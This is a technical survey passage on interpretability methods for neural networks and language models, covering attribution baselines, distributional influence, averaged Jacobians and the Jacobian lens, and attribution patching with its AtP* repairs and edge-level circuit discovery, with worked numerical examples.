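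Attribution also depends on the baseline in a simpler case, when the same image has two numerical encodings. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit networks that give the same outputs. One receives brightness values from 0 to 1, and the other receives values from $-1$ to 0 and has its biases adjusted to compensate. Their gradients are identical, but gradient times input differs, as does integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline. In the small network, subtracting 1 from both inputs and adjusting the biases turns the input $(4, 1)$ into $(3, 0)$. The output stays 7 and the gradient stays $(1, -5)$, but gradient times input changes from 4 and $-5$ to 3 and 0. Integrated gradients gives consistent results if the baseline is a black image in both encodings.

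*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, for features that are strongly correlated. Two equally accurate models can then rely on different features, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must differ between them. No ranking that orders every pair of features can therefore be both faithful to each model and stable, meaning the same across models. This matters more to someone who wants to learn which features are important in the world than to someone studying one particular network.

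### Text models and hidden layers

Similar tests now exist for text. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines which words attribution methods rank highest in models fine-tuned with ten different random seeds. Some methods favoured certain kinds of words or positions in the text. These preferences differed between methods applied to the same model, so at least some of them must come from the methods rather than the model. The comparison can't show which method is most biased. Some disagreement is also legitimate, since measures of sensitivity and contribution should sometimes rank words differently.

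Most of the experiments in this section tested maps of the input, and their results may not hold for attributions to hidden units. In the small network, for example, the input gradient jumps when $h_2$ switches on, but the gradient at the hidden layer is always $(3, -2)$. The softmax result does apply to hidden layers. The example with $f$ and $k$ also applies if $x$ is a hidden unit's activation and the attribution is its conductance.

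A researcher can check an attribution to hidden units by ablating those units in the same network. In the earlier comparisons with conductance, gradient times activation predicted the effect of removing single filters well. But setting many units to zero may produce activations that don't occur in normal use, just as grey holes in a photograph produce unusual inputs. Retraining wouldn't solve this, because it would show whether some network can work without those units rather than whether the original relies on them. Replacing a unit's activation with its average, or with its value on another input, is often less disruptive.

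## Averaging the Jacobian over many inputs

The gradient at one input reflects both the network's general behaviour and details specific to that input, such as which units are on. In the earlier zebra example, the class score is $y = 2z_1 - 7\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2 - 3)$. The gradient is $(2, 0)$ for three of the four photographs, which makes the second unit look irrelevant, and $(2, -7)$ for the fourth, which makes the second unit look more important than the first. The average over all four, $(2, -1.75)$, describes the group of photographs better than any single gradient.

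### Influence over a distribution of inputs

Leino and colleagues turned this average into a general measure, which they called distributional influence. For a slice $f(x) = g(h(x))$ with hidden layer $z = h(x)$, the influence of hidden unit $j$ is

$$\chi_j(f, P) = \int \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{z = h(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

The researcher chooses the slice, the number that $f$ returns (the quantity of interest), and the distribution of inputs $P$ (the distribution of interest). If $P$ contains a single photograph, the influence is the ordinary gradient. If it contains every photograph of a cat, the influence shows which units the "cat" score is generally sensitive to. If it contains the points on a line from a baseline to an input, the result is the internal influence that the inventors of conductance criticised because its sign can differ from the sign of a unit's contribution.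 SmoothGrad's average over noisy copies of an image also fits the definition.

Leino and colleagues first tested whether units with a high average influence on a class also matter for individual images. For five ImageNet classes, they set units in a late layer of VGG16 to zero, starting with the most influential. Ranking the units by their class average lowered the class score almost as quickly as ranking them separately for each image. Pixel rankings from integrated gradients did not generalise in this way. The pixels that show a chainsaw change from one photograph to the next, but a late hidden unit can respond to the chainsaw wherever it appears.

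They then kept only the units with the most positive and most negative average influence on a class and set the rest of the layer to zero. This table gives the recall, the share of a class's images that the network labels correctly:

| Class | Full network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
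| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Precision was 1.0 throughout, so the higher recall did not come from applying the label to other classes. The best selections used fewer than a quarter of the layer's 4,096 units, and as few as 1 percent, or about 40 units, could match the full network on a class. When Leino and colleagues chose units by activation, they needed at least half the layer to match the full network, and selections of about 1 percent had a recall of zero.

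They picked the number of units that gave the best recall, so the gains over the full network are probably somewhat overstated. The comparison between influence and activation is fairer because both methods had this advantage. Recall can exceed the full network's because zeroing the other units removes evidence for competing classes. A small selection of units is therefore enough to recognise a class, but the full network may still use other units.

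### One matrix for a relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, averaged whole Jacobians instead of gradients. They studied how language models complete factual statements such as "Miles Davis plays the", where the answer is "trumpet". Let $s$ be the hidden state in a middle layer at the subject's last token (a word or part of one), and let $o$ be the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the next token. The layers in between compute $o = F(s)$, with the rest of the prompt held fixed.

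Near an example $s_i$ with Jacobian $J_i$, the first-order approximation is

$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i(s - s_i) = J_i s + \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

Hernandez and colleagues averaged both parts over $n$ examples of the same relation:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big), \qquad \mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

The result is an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), and it works only if $F$ is nearly linear across the subjects. Suppose $F(s) = s^2$ and the examples are at $s = 1$ and $s = 3$. The tangent lines there have slopes 2 and 6 and constants $-1$ and $-9$, so with $\beta = 1$ the averaged map is $4s - 5$. At $s = 2$ it gives 3, close to the true value of 4, but at $s = 10$ it gives 35 instead of 100.

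The scaling factor $\beta$ is greater than 1 and takes one value per model. Language models normalise the length of their hidden states, so a Jacobian can predict the direction of a change well but get its size wrong. Hernandez and colleagues found that $W$ consistently underestimated the size, which $\beta$ corrects. Xia and Kalita (2025) used a factor of 7 in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*.

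Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using eight examples per relation. They defined faithfulness as how often the map and the full model predict the same first token of the answer for a new subject, and they tested only facts that the model knew. Faithfulness exceeded 60 percent in almost half of the relations. The map failed on some relations that the model handled correctly, such as naming a company's CEO, so the model probably computes those answers less linearly.

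Linear regression on the same eight examples did worse. Each example gives a regression only one input vector and one output vector, which is very little for fitting a matrix with millions of entries, whereas the Jacobian at one example contains a rate of change for every entry.

They also used the map in reverse to find a change to $s$ that would make the model give a different answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. These edits often worked, which is evidence that the matrix captures how the answer depends on the subject's hidden state.

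The name LRE comes from linear relational embedding, a method that Paccanaro and Hinton published in 2001. It learned a vector for each concept and a matrix for each relation, so that multiplying a concept's vector by a relation's matrix gave the vector of the related concept. Hernandez and colleagues found similar matrices in language models that nobody had trained to represent relations this way, but they also had to add the constant $b$.

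Xia and Kalita tested the mean Jacobian without the constant or the scaling factor, which is closer to the 2001 method. Their results for GPT-J, in percent faithfulness, use the best layer for each relation:

| | Word forms, such as plurals | Other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Jacobian alone | 90 | 40 |
| With constant and scaling factor | 95 | 61 |

The matrix accounts for nearly all of the full map's performance on word forms. In a separate test on another model, Llama 7B, the mean Jacobian alone scored only 19 percent at naming an object's colour, compared with 70 percent for the full map. Adding only the constant to the subject's hidden state scored 45 percent, probably because the constant makes colour words more likely in general.

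### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from the AI company Anthropic, averages the Jacobian over ordinary text instead of examples of a single relation. At each token position, a transformer carries a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates what a vector from an earlier layer would contribute to those scores.

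Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and let $h_{\text{final},t'}$ be its final value at the same or a later position $t'$. The lens matrix for layer $\ell$ is the average Jacobian between the two:

$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{prompts}}\;\sum_{t \le t'} \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of such pairs of positions in the prompts, which are 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens. To read a hidden state $h_\ell$, a program computes

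$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The function norm is the model's own final normalisation.

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to output a word with how it uses the concept in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts is meant to keep only the general disposition.

Fitting the lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each entry of the final vector. Each pass starts from that entry at every position at once, so it sums the effects on all later positions. In their main experiments, Anthropic's researchers measured effects on the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

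#### Each lens vector is a distributional influence

The J-lens vector for a token is the corresponding row of $W_U J_\ell$. To relate it to Leino and colleagues' definition, let $w^\top$ be the token's row of $W_U$, and let the quantity of interest be the token's linear score, $q = w^\top h_{\text{final},t'}$. Its average gradient at layer $\ell$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial q}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[w^\top\,\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] = w^\top J_\ell$$

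The vector $w$ is the same for every prompt, so it can move outside the average. The left side is a distributional influence whose distribution of interest is the set of prompts and position pairs. The right side is the token's J-lens vector. Computing this vector for only one token therefore takes one backward pass per prompt instead of thousands.

This derivation applies to the linear score, before the final normalisation. Normalisation divides by a number that varies between prompts, so that divisor can't be moved outside the average. However, the divisor doesn't affect the ranking in a readout. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that, for a given hidden state, it is the same positive number for every token. The ranking therefore depends only on the dot product of the hidden state with each token's lens vector, computed after multiplying each entry of $w$ by a fixed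 gain the model learned for its normalisation.

The dot product is gradient times activation, summed over the whole layer, with an average gradient in place of the current one. Leino and colleagues used average gradients to rank units by sensitivity, whereas the lens combines them with a new activation to estimate contributions relative to a state of zero. The similarity is mathematical, and the J-lens paper cites Hernandez and colleagues for the idea of averaging Jacobians.

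#### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate hidden state. This is the J-lens with $J_\ell$ replaced by the identity matrix, so it assumes that a concept has the same direction in every layer. Suppose the token "red" has the unembedding row $(1, 0)$, and $J_\ell$ has rows $(0.2, 0.9)$ and $(0.7, 0.1)$. The direction for "red" is $(1, 0)$ in the logit lens and $(0.2, 0.9)$ in the J-lens. For the hidden state $(0, 1)$, the score for "red" is 0 with the logit lens and 0.9 with the J-lens.

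The tuned lens trains a matrix and a constant for each layer to predict the model's final output. Anthropic's researchers compared it with the J-lens and the logit lens on a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as it moved up the layers. The logit lens showed only fragments of words in the first 58 percent of the layers, and "Mars" and "red" after that. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the way up and mostly missed "Mars".

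A trained map can skip ahead like this because it uses any correlation that helps it predict the output. Suppose the context sets both a hidden value $h$ and the output $y$ to the same number $c$, but the network doesn't use $h$ to compute $y$. Regressing $y$ on $h$ gives a slope of 1, but the derivative of $y$ with respect to $h$ is 0.

In one special case, the two approaches agree. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, apply a result known as Stein's lemma. For a single Gaussian variable $h$ with density $p$, mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, integration by parts gives

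$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(h)(h - \mu)]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}$$

The last expression is the least-squares slope. For $f(h) = h^3$ and a standard normal $h$, the mean derivative and the slope are both 3. If $h$ is instead $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the mean derivative is still 3 but the slope is 1.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* objects that hidden states in transformers are far from Gaussian, because a few values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The lemma also treats the output as a function of $h$ alone. In a transformer, the output also depends on other positions, whose hidden states are correlated with $h$, so the context can still determine both values.

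### Evidence that the lens finds what the model uses

Anthropic's researchers tested the J-lens mainly on their own Claude models. They assembled six sets of prompts that required the model to infer a known intermediate concept, such as "Mars", that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than both other lenses did on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. Even a J-lens fitted on only ten prompts beat the other two lenses.

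To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers changed the hidden state along them. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the readout before the model answered. They swapped the hidden state's components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors, and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item in the model's top five answers in 88 percent of trials.

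They also computed a separate vector for each concept from the model's activations and split it in two. The part they could build from 16 J-lens vectors held only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance, but swapping along it succeeded in 59 percent of trials. Swapping along the remainder succeeded in 5 percent, even after they rescaled both parts to the same size. The lens therefore finds the part of a concept's representation that the model needs to name the concept.

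Some of this success is expected, since the lens vectors are defined by their effect on output words. Swapping intermediate concepts is a harder test because the model has to compute a different answer from the new concept. It did so much more often with J-lens swaps than with swaps based on the other two lenses.

#### An invited review

Anthropic asked outside researchers for commentaries on the work and published those by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote one of the commentaries, which includes an independent replication.

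Nanda considered the swaps of intermediate concepts some of the strongest evidence and looked for a simpler explanation. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model has to identify France and then Paris. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are similar, swapping "France" might work only because it partly swaps "Paris". In that case, swapping "Paris" directly should work at least as well. But in Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept was significantly more effective than swapping the answer. In Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so the simpler explanation is harder to rule out there.

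The replication reproduced several findings with a lens fitted on just 25 prompts. Nanda concluded that the lens is clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model but less useful for confirming them. It can identify only concepts that have a single token, and Nanda expects it to produce false positives. Removing a lens vector may also change a model's behaviour merely by making a word harder to output. Nanda attributes most of the measured advantage over the logit lens to including effects on later positions.

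### Does predicting the next token test the lens?

In an independent experiment on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, the logit lens outperformed the J-lens. The experiment used 60 prompts and compared how highly each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the version with 124 million parameters, and at 22 of 23 layers in the version with 355 million. In the early layers of the small version, the J-lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1st and 43rd.

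Fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the J-lens's average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but the J-lens still did worse in the comparison at every layer.

The J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting Claude's next token, which Anthropic's researchers call "a feature rather than a defect". Next-token prediction is a poor test of the J-lens because, if the next word is "red" and the model is still identifying which planet the question refers to, a readout of "Mars" is useful but counts as a failure.

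A lens can also score well on the ranking measure by ranking common tokens highly. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in $J_\ell$, the J-lens scored best at 7 of the 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them generic, such as commas.

A second measure, the score for tokens one to five positions ahead, is closer to the lens's purpose because the J-lens includes effects on later positions. At layer 9 of the small model, the J-lens scored 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens, corresponding to a probability thousands of times smaller. This result is harder to dismiss, but the measure still checks the words of one text, whereas the lens estimates what a hidden state tends to make the model say across many texts.

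GPT-2 also suits the logit lens, which fails entirely on some other models, such as BLOOM and OPT, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes. The experiment shows that the J-lens predicts GPT-2's output badly. Testing whether it can read GPT-2's intermediate concepts would require prompts that such a small model can solve and whose intermediate steps are known.

### Effects that cancel

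An average can hide an effect that is present at every input. Suppose $y = sh$, where the rest of the input sets $s$ to $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. The derivative with respect to $h$ is $s$, so its mean is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0$$

Distributional influence makes $h$ look irrelevant, even though changing $h$ always changes $y$ by the same amount. The sentiment network described earlier behaves similarly, since the word "bad" lowers the running sentiment in most contexts but raises it after "not".

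Averaging the absolute or squared derivative gives 1 and shows that $h$ matters, as it does for pruning scores. But this discards the sign, so a lens built this way can't show whether a hidden state promotes or suppresses a word. Another option is to average over a narrower distribution, such as only inputs with $s = +1$, which also gives a derivative of 1. Hernandez and colleagues similarly averaged within one relation at a time.

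*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* measures how much of an effect survives the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1 in the hidden layer,

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect that a small change along $v$ has on the final layer. The factor $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction of $a(v)$ that remains after averaging over later positions within a text, and $\rho_c$ is the fraction of the result that remains after also averaging over texts. Both factors lie between 0 and 1. In the example, $a = 1$ and $\rho_c = 0$. If $s$ were $+1$ in seven of every eight texts, the mean derivative and $\rho_c$ would both be $7/8 - 1/8 = 0.75$.

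The lens therefore favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across positions and texts. A direction can have these properties even if the activations vary little along it. This fits Anthropic's finding that the part of a hidden state that can be built from a few lens vectors accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance.

The theory was tested on a two-layer transformer trained on artificial sequences. The model had to track three hidden two-state variables. For each variable, a key in the previous token determined whether the displayed state was correct or reversed. The key's average value was 0, 0.75 or 1, depending on the variable, and the theory predicts that $\rho_c$ equals that average. The lens ranked the three variables in the predicted order, but $\rho_c$ was well above 0 for the variable whose key averaged 0, which should have cancelled completely.

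A network can avoid cancellation by applying the sign $s$ early. If one layer computes $u = sh$ and the next computes $y = u$, the average derivative of $y$ is 0 with respect to $h$ but 1 with respect to $u$. An average derivative of zero at one layer therefore doesn't show that the information there is unimportant, because its influence may be visible one layer later.

Averaging Jacobians also changes their singular values. Suppose a layer has the Jacobian $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$ on one input and $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 1)$ on another. On each input, it scales one direction ten times as much as the other, but the average, $\mathrm{diag}(0.55, 0.55)$, scales both equally. In four open language models, the singular values of the mean Jacobian differed clearly from those of the individual Jacobians.

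Cancellation is a serious problem when the goal is to learn whether a hidden value matters. It is less of a problem for the J-lens, which aims to find what a hidden state generally disposes the model to say. A direction that promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it in the other half does not generally dispose the model to say that word.

### What dominates the average

A few large values can also dominate a mean. Nine gradients of 1 and one of 91 have an average of 10, which is not close to any of them. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total. In many of these pairs, the two positions were the same or close together. Others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or depended on many earlier ones.

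Much of the full average may be noise, since Yan and colleagues got better readouts when they used only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the largest Jacobians. Extreme prompts seem to be less of a problem. Anthropic's researchers got similar results when they replaced the mean over prompts with the median.

The lens is least reliable in roughly the first third of the layers, where its readouts are mostly unintelligible. Either these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian fails to read what they contain. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* provides evidence that the Jacobian is at least part of the cause. The R-lens keeps the averaging but changes the backward pass with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, such as treating the divisor in each normalisation as a constant. It therefore no longer averages the true derivative.

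On the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens showed "basketball" at the token "Jordan" by layer 4, and the J-lens did not until layer 20. In nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept lowered accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than removing the J-lens direction did. The R-lens's advantage in finding known concepts generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models.

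## Linearising a transformer on one prompt

Researchers often want to know details about a single prompt, such as which words led to the model's answer and which attention heads carried the information. Averaging a Jacobian over many prompts removes these details, so researchers linearise the transformer at one prompt instead, much as earlier work linearised an image classifier at a single photograph.

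### How much of a word remains in its hidden state

Attention mixes the vectors of different tokens, but many studies still treat the vector above the word "cat" as a representation of "cat". Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to check this assumption in BERT. Their measure, hidden token attribution, is

$$c^{\ell}_{i,j} = \frac{\left\|\partial e^{\ell}_j / \partial x_i\right\|}{\sum_k \left\|\partial e^{\ell}_j / \partial x_k\right\|}$$

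where $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$ and $e^{\ell}_j$ is the hidden vector at position $j$ after layer $\ell$. Each derivative is a whole Jacobian matrix, which the norm reduces to one number. If the norms for three input tokens are 3, 1 and 1, their shares are 60, 20 and 20 percent.

They computed the shares for 408 examples from a collection of paraphrases:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
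|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a token in its own hidden vector (%) | 30.6 | 14.4 | 10.7 |
| Positions where another token has a larger share (%) | 0 | 18 | 30 |

The examples averaged 58 tokens, so an equal share for each token would be under 2 percent. Even after the last layer, a token's own share was about six times that. Most of the rest came from nearby words, although distant words mattered more in later layers.

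These shares are relative sensitivities, although Brunner and colleagues call them contributions. A share of 10.7 percent doesn't mean that the vector has lost nine tenths of the information about its word. A trained linear map, followed by a search for the closest input token, identified 93 percent of the tokens from their last-layer vectors.

Attention weights are a less reliable guide to how tokens are mixed. If two tokens pass on the same vector through a head, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same output as weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has more tokens than a head has dimensions (64 in BERT), infinitely many attention patterns can produce the same output. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) applied hidden token attribution to individual heads to compare what each head attends to with what its output depends on.

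### Holding attention fixed

A head's output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $W$ is a fixed matrix of the head's weights, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The output is not linear in the vectors because $A_{ij}$ also depends on them. If we hold the attention weights at the values they have on one prompt, the head only takes weighted sums and is therefore linear.

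Freezing a head's attention weights changes its derivative. Suppose a head outputs $a x_1 + (1 - a)x_2$, with $a = \mathrm{sigmoid}(x_1 - x_2)$. At $x_1 = 1.1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the weight $a$ is 0.75. With $a$ frozen, the output rises by 0.75 for each unit of $x_1$, but the true derivative is 0.96. The difference comes from the effect of $x_1$ on $a$.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues used this kind of linearity in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* to split transformers with one or two layers into separate paths from input to output. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream. If two layers multiply the stream by matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$ before adding, together they compute

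$$(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1$$

The four terms are the path that skips both layers, the two paths through a single layer, and the path through both. With the numbers 0.5 and $-0.4$ in place of the matrices, the terms are 1, 0.5, $-0.4$ and $-0.2$. They add up to 0.9, which is also $1.5 \times 0.6$.

The number of paths doubles with every layer, so a 12-layer transformer has 4,096. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* that earlier path analyses often ignored or simplified the nonlinear parts, for instance by leaving out normalisation. They instead replace these parts with Taylor expansions and keep the error as an explicit remainder.

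Like the detached Jacobian, frozen attention leaves out why a head attends to one token rather than another.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures the effect of an activation directly by replacing it with the activation from a second prompt. The two prompts usually differ in one detail. In an example from Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt ends with "Mary gave the bag to", so the answer becomes "John". The metric $m$ is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

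Activation patching needs a new run of the model for every activation. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save every activation.
3. Run backwards from the metric on the corrupted prompt to get its derivative with respect to every activation.
4. For each activation, multiply the difference between the two prompts by the derivative.

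For an activation $a$, the estimate is

$$m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four runs, which makes it roughly 30,000 times faster.

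The procedure works in either direction. If we start from the clean prompt and use zero as the replacement value, the estimate is

$$(0 - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a} = -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

This is the 1988 gate derivative with its sign reversed. If the metric is the training error, it is Mozer and Smolensky's estimate of relevance. Nanda also describes a single-prompt version, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient to approximate the effect of setting that weight to zero.

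#### One case that works and one that fails

When only one attention score changes, the resulting attention weight is a sigmoid of that score. Suppose the metric is ten times the attention weight, and we patch the score from the clean prompt into the corrupted run:

| | Moderate attention | Saturated attention |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the corrupted prompt | −0.4 | −6 |
| Score on the clean prompt | 0.4 | 6 |
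| Attention weight, corrupted | 0.401 | 0.002 |
| Attention weight, clean | 0.599 | 0.998 |
| True effect of patching | 1.97 | 9.95 |
| Attribution patching | 1.92 | 0.30 |

In the first column, the sigmoid is nearly straight between the two scores, and the estimate is only about 3 percent too low. In the second, the derivative at the corrupted score is close to zero, so the estimate misses almost all of the effect.

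#### Large changes and normalisation

Nanda compared the estimates with real patching on GPT-2 small. They were good for attention heads and most layer outputs, but bad for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer. (MLP layers are the layers of ordinary hidden units that alternate with attention.)

Normalisation is one reason a linear approximation can mispredict the effect of patching. Suppose the residual stream is $(1, 0)$ on one prompt and $(0, 1)$ on the other, and the model divides it by its length. Both vectors already have length 1, so patching the second into the first changes the normalised vector from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The derivative at $(1, 0)$ is zero along the vector itself, since moving in that direction changes only its length, so the linear approximation gives $(1, 1)$. Treating the divisor as a constant gives the correct answer here.

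Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculated in *AtP* that fixing the divisor generally reduces the error when the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, but often increases it when they are close together. They kept the true derivative because patching a single head or neuron usually changes the residual stream only slightly.

### Repairing the estimate

Kramár and colleagues were mainly concerned with important components that attribution patching misses. Overestimating a component's importance does little harm, because researchers can actually patch the top candidates and discard the false positives. But they can't find the missed components by patching everything, because a language model with 70 billion parameters has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

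Many of the worst misses were for queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention scores. The first repair recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and uses the derivative only for the rest of the model. In the saturated example, the weight changes by 0.995 and the metric's derivative with respect to the weight is 10, so the repaired estimate is 9.95, which equals the true effect. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than running the model twice.

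The second repair deals with effects that cancel. A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is $-0.9$, so the total is 0.1. If the linear approximation overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11 percent, the estimated total is $1 - 0.999 = 0.001$, one hundredth of the true value.

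GradDrop remedies this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, taking the absolute value of each estimate, and averaging them. Suppose a model has ten layers, the component is in the first, and its indirect effect passes only through the sixth. Blocking the sixth layer gives an estimate of 1, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.001. The formula divides the sum by nine, one less than the number of layers, so the new estimate is $1.008/9 = 0.11$. GradDrop takes one backward pass per layer, though reusing intermediate results roughly halves that.

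Kramár and colleagues examined the three most serious misses among neurons that GradDrop corrected in a model with 12 billion parameters. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a typical ratio of 0.77 among components with a direct effect. This is strong evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

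The complete method, AtP\*, combines both repairs. In tests on models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any of the alternatives, such as patching random groups, and the repairs generally improved it. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

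These tests measured whether the method ranked components correctly, not whether it estimated the size of their effects accurately. They mostly patched corrupted activations into the clean run. On the task with names, AtP\* did notably worse when patching clean activations into the corrupted run, as Nanda did, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation.

### From components to connections

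An important head may matter only because of one later head that reads its output. To find such connections, researchers estimate the effect of patching a single edge, which is the part of one component's output that enters another component's input. In a transformer, a component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier ones, so the estimate for an edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial (\text{input of } v)}$$

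where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $L$ is the loss on the clean prompt. The edges that matter for a task form a circuit. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that removing the edges with the lowest estimates recovered known circuits better, on average, than earlier automated methods that patched edges for real.

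A circuit can resemble a known one and still fail to do the task. Therefore, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) tested circuits by corrupting every edge outside them. Their faithfulness score is 1 if the model then performs as well as on the clean prompt, and 0 if it does no better than on the corrupted prompt.

#### Integrated gradients on edges

To deal with saturation, Hanna and colleagues averaged the gradient over points between the two prompts. Words have no intermediate values, but their embeddings do, so a program can run the model on blends of the two sets of embeddings. The score is

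$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial (\text{input of } v)}\right|_{x' + \frac{k}{n}(x - x')}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings. They used only five points. In the saturated example, if the attention score rises steadily from $-6$ to 6 along the path, five points give an estimate of 9.84, close to the true 9.95.

This score multiplies the average gradient by the total change in $z_u$ instead of following the change step by step, as conductance does, so the scores needn't add up to the change in the loss.

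Averaging also makes it possible to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. This divergence is at its minimum of zero on the unpatched clean prompt, so its gradient there is also zero and plain attribution patching gives every edge a score of zero. Le Cun and colleagues faced the same problem with trained networks in 1989 and used second derivatives. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) similarly proposes a second-order correction for attribution patching.

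Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges between its heads and MLP layers:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Naming the recipient, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to" | Both gradient methods levelled off near 0.6, while real patching quickly exceeded 0.8 |
| Gender bias in pronouns | Both did worse than real patching in circuits of up to 500 edges, but still exceeded 0.8 |
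| Choosing a later year | Averaging raised faithfulness by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Naming a capital's country | Averaging raised it by at least 0.2 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | The plain method's circuits failed completely below 1,000 edges |
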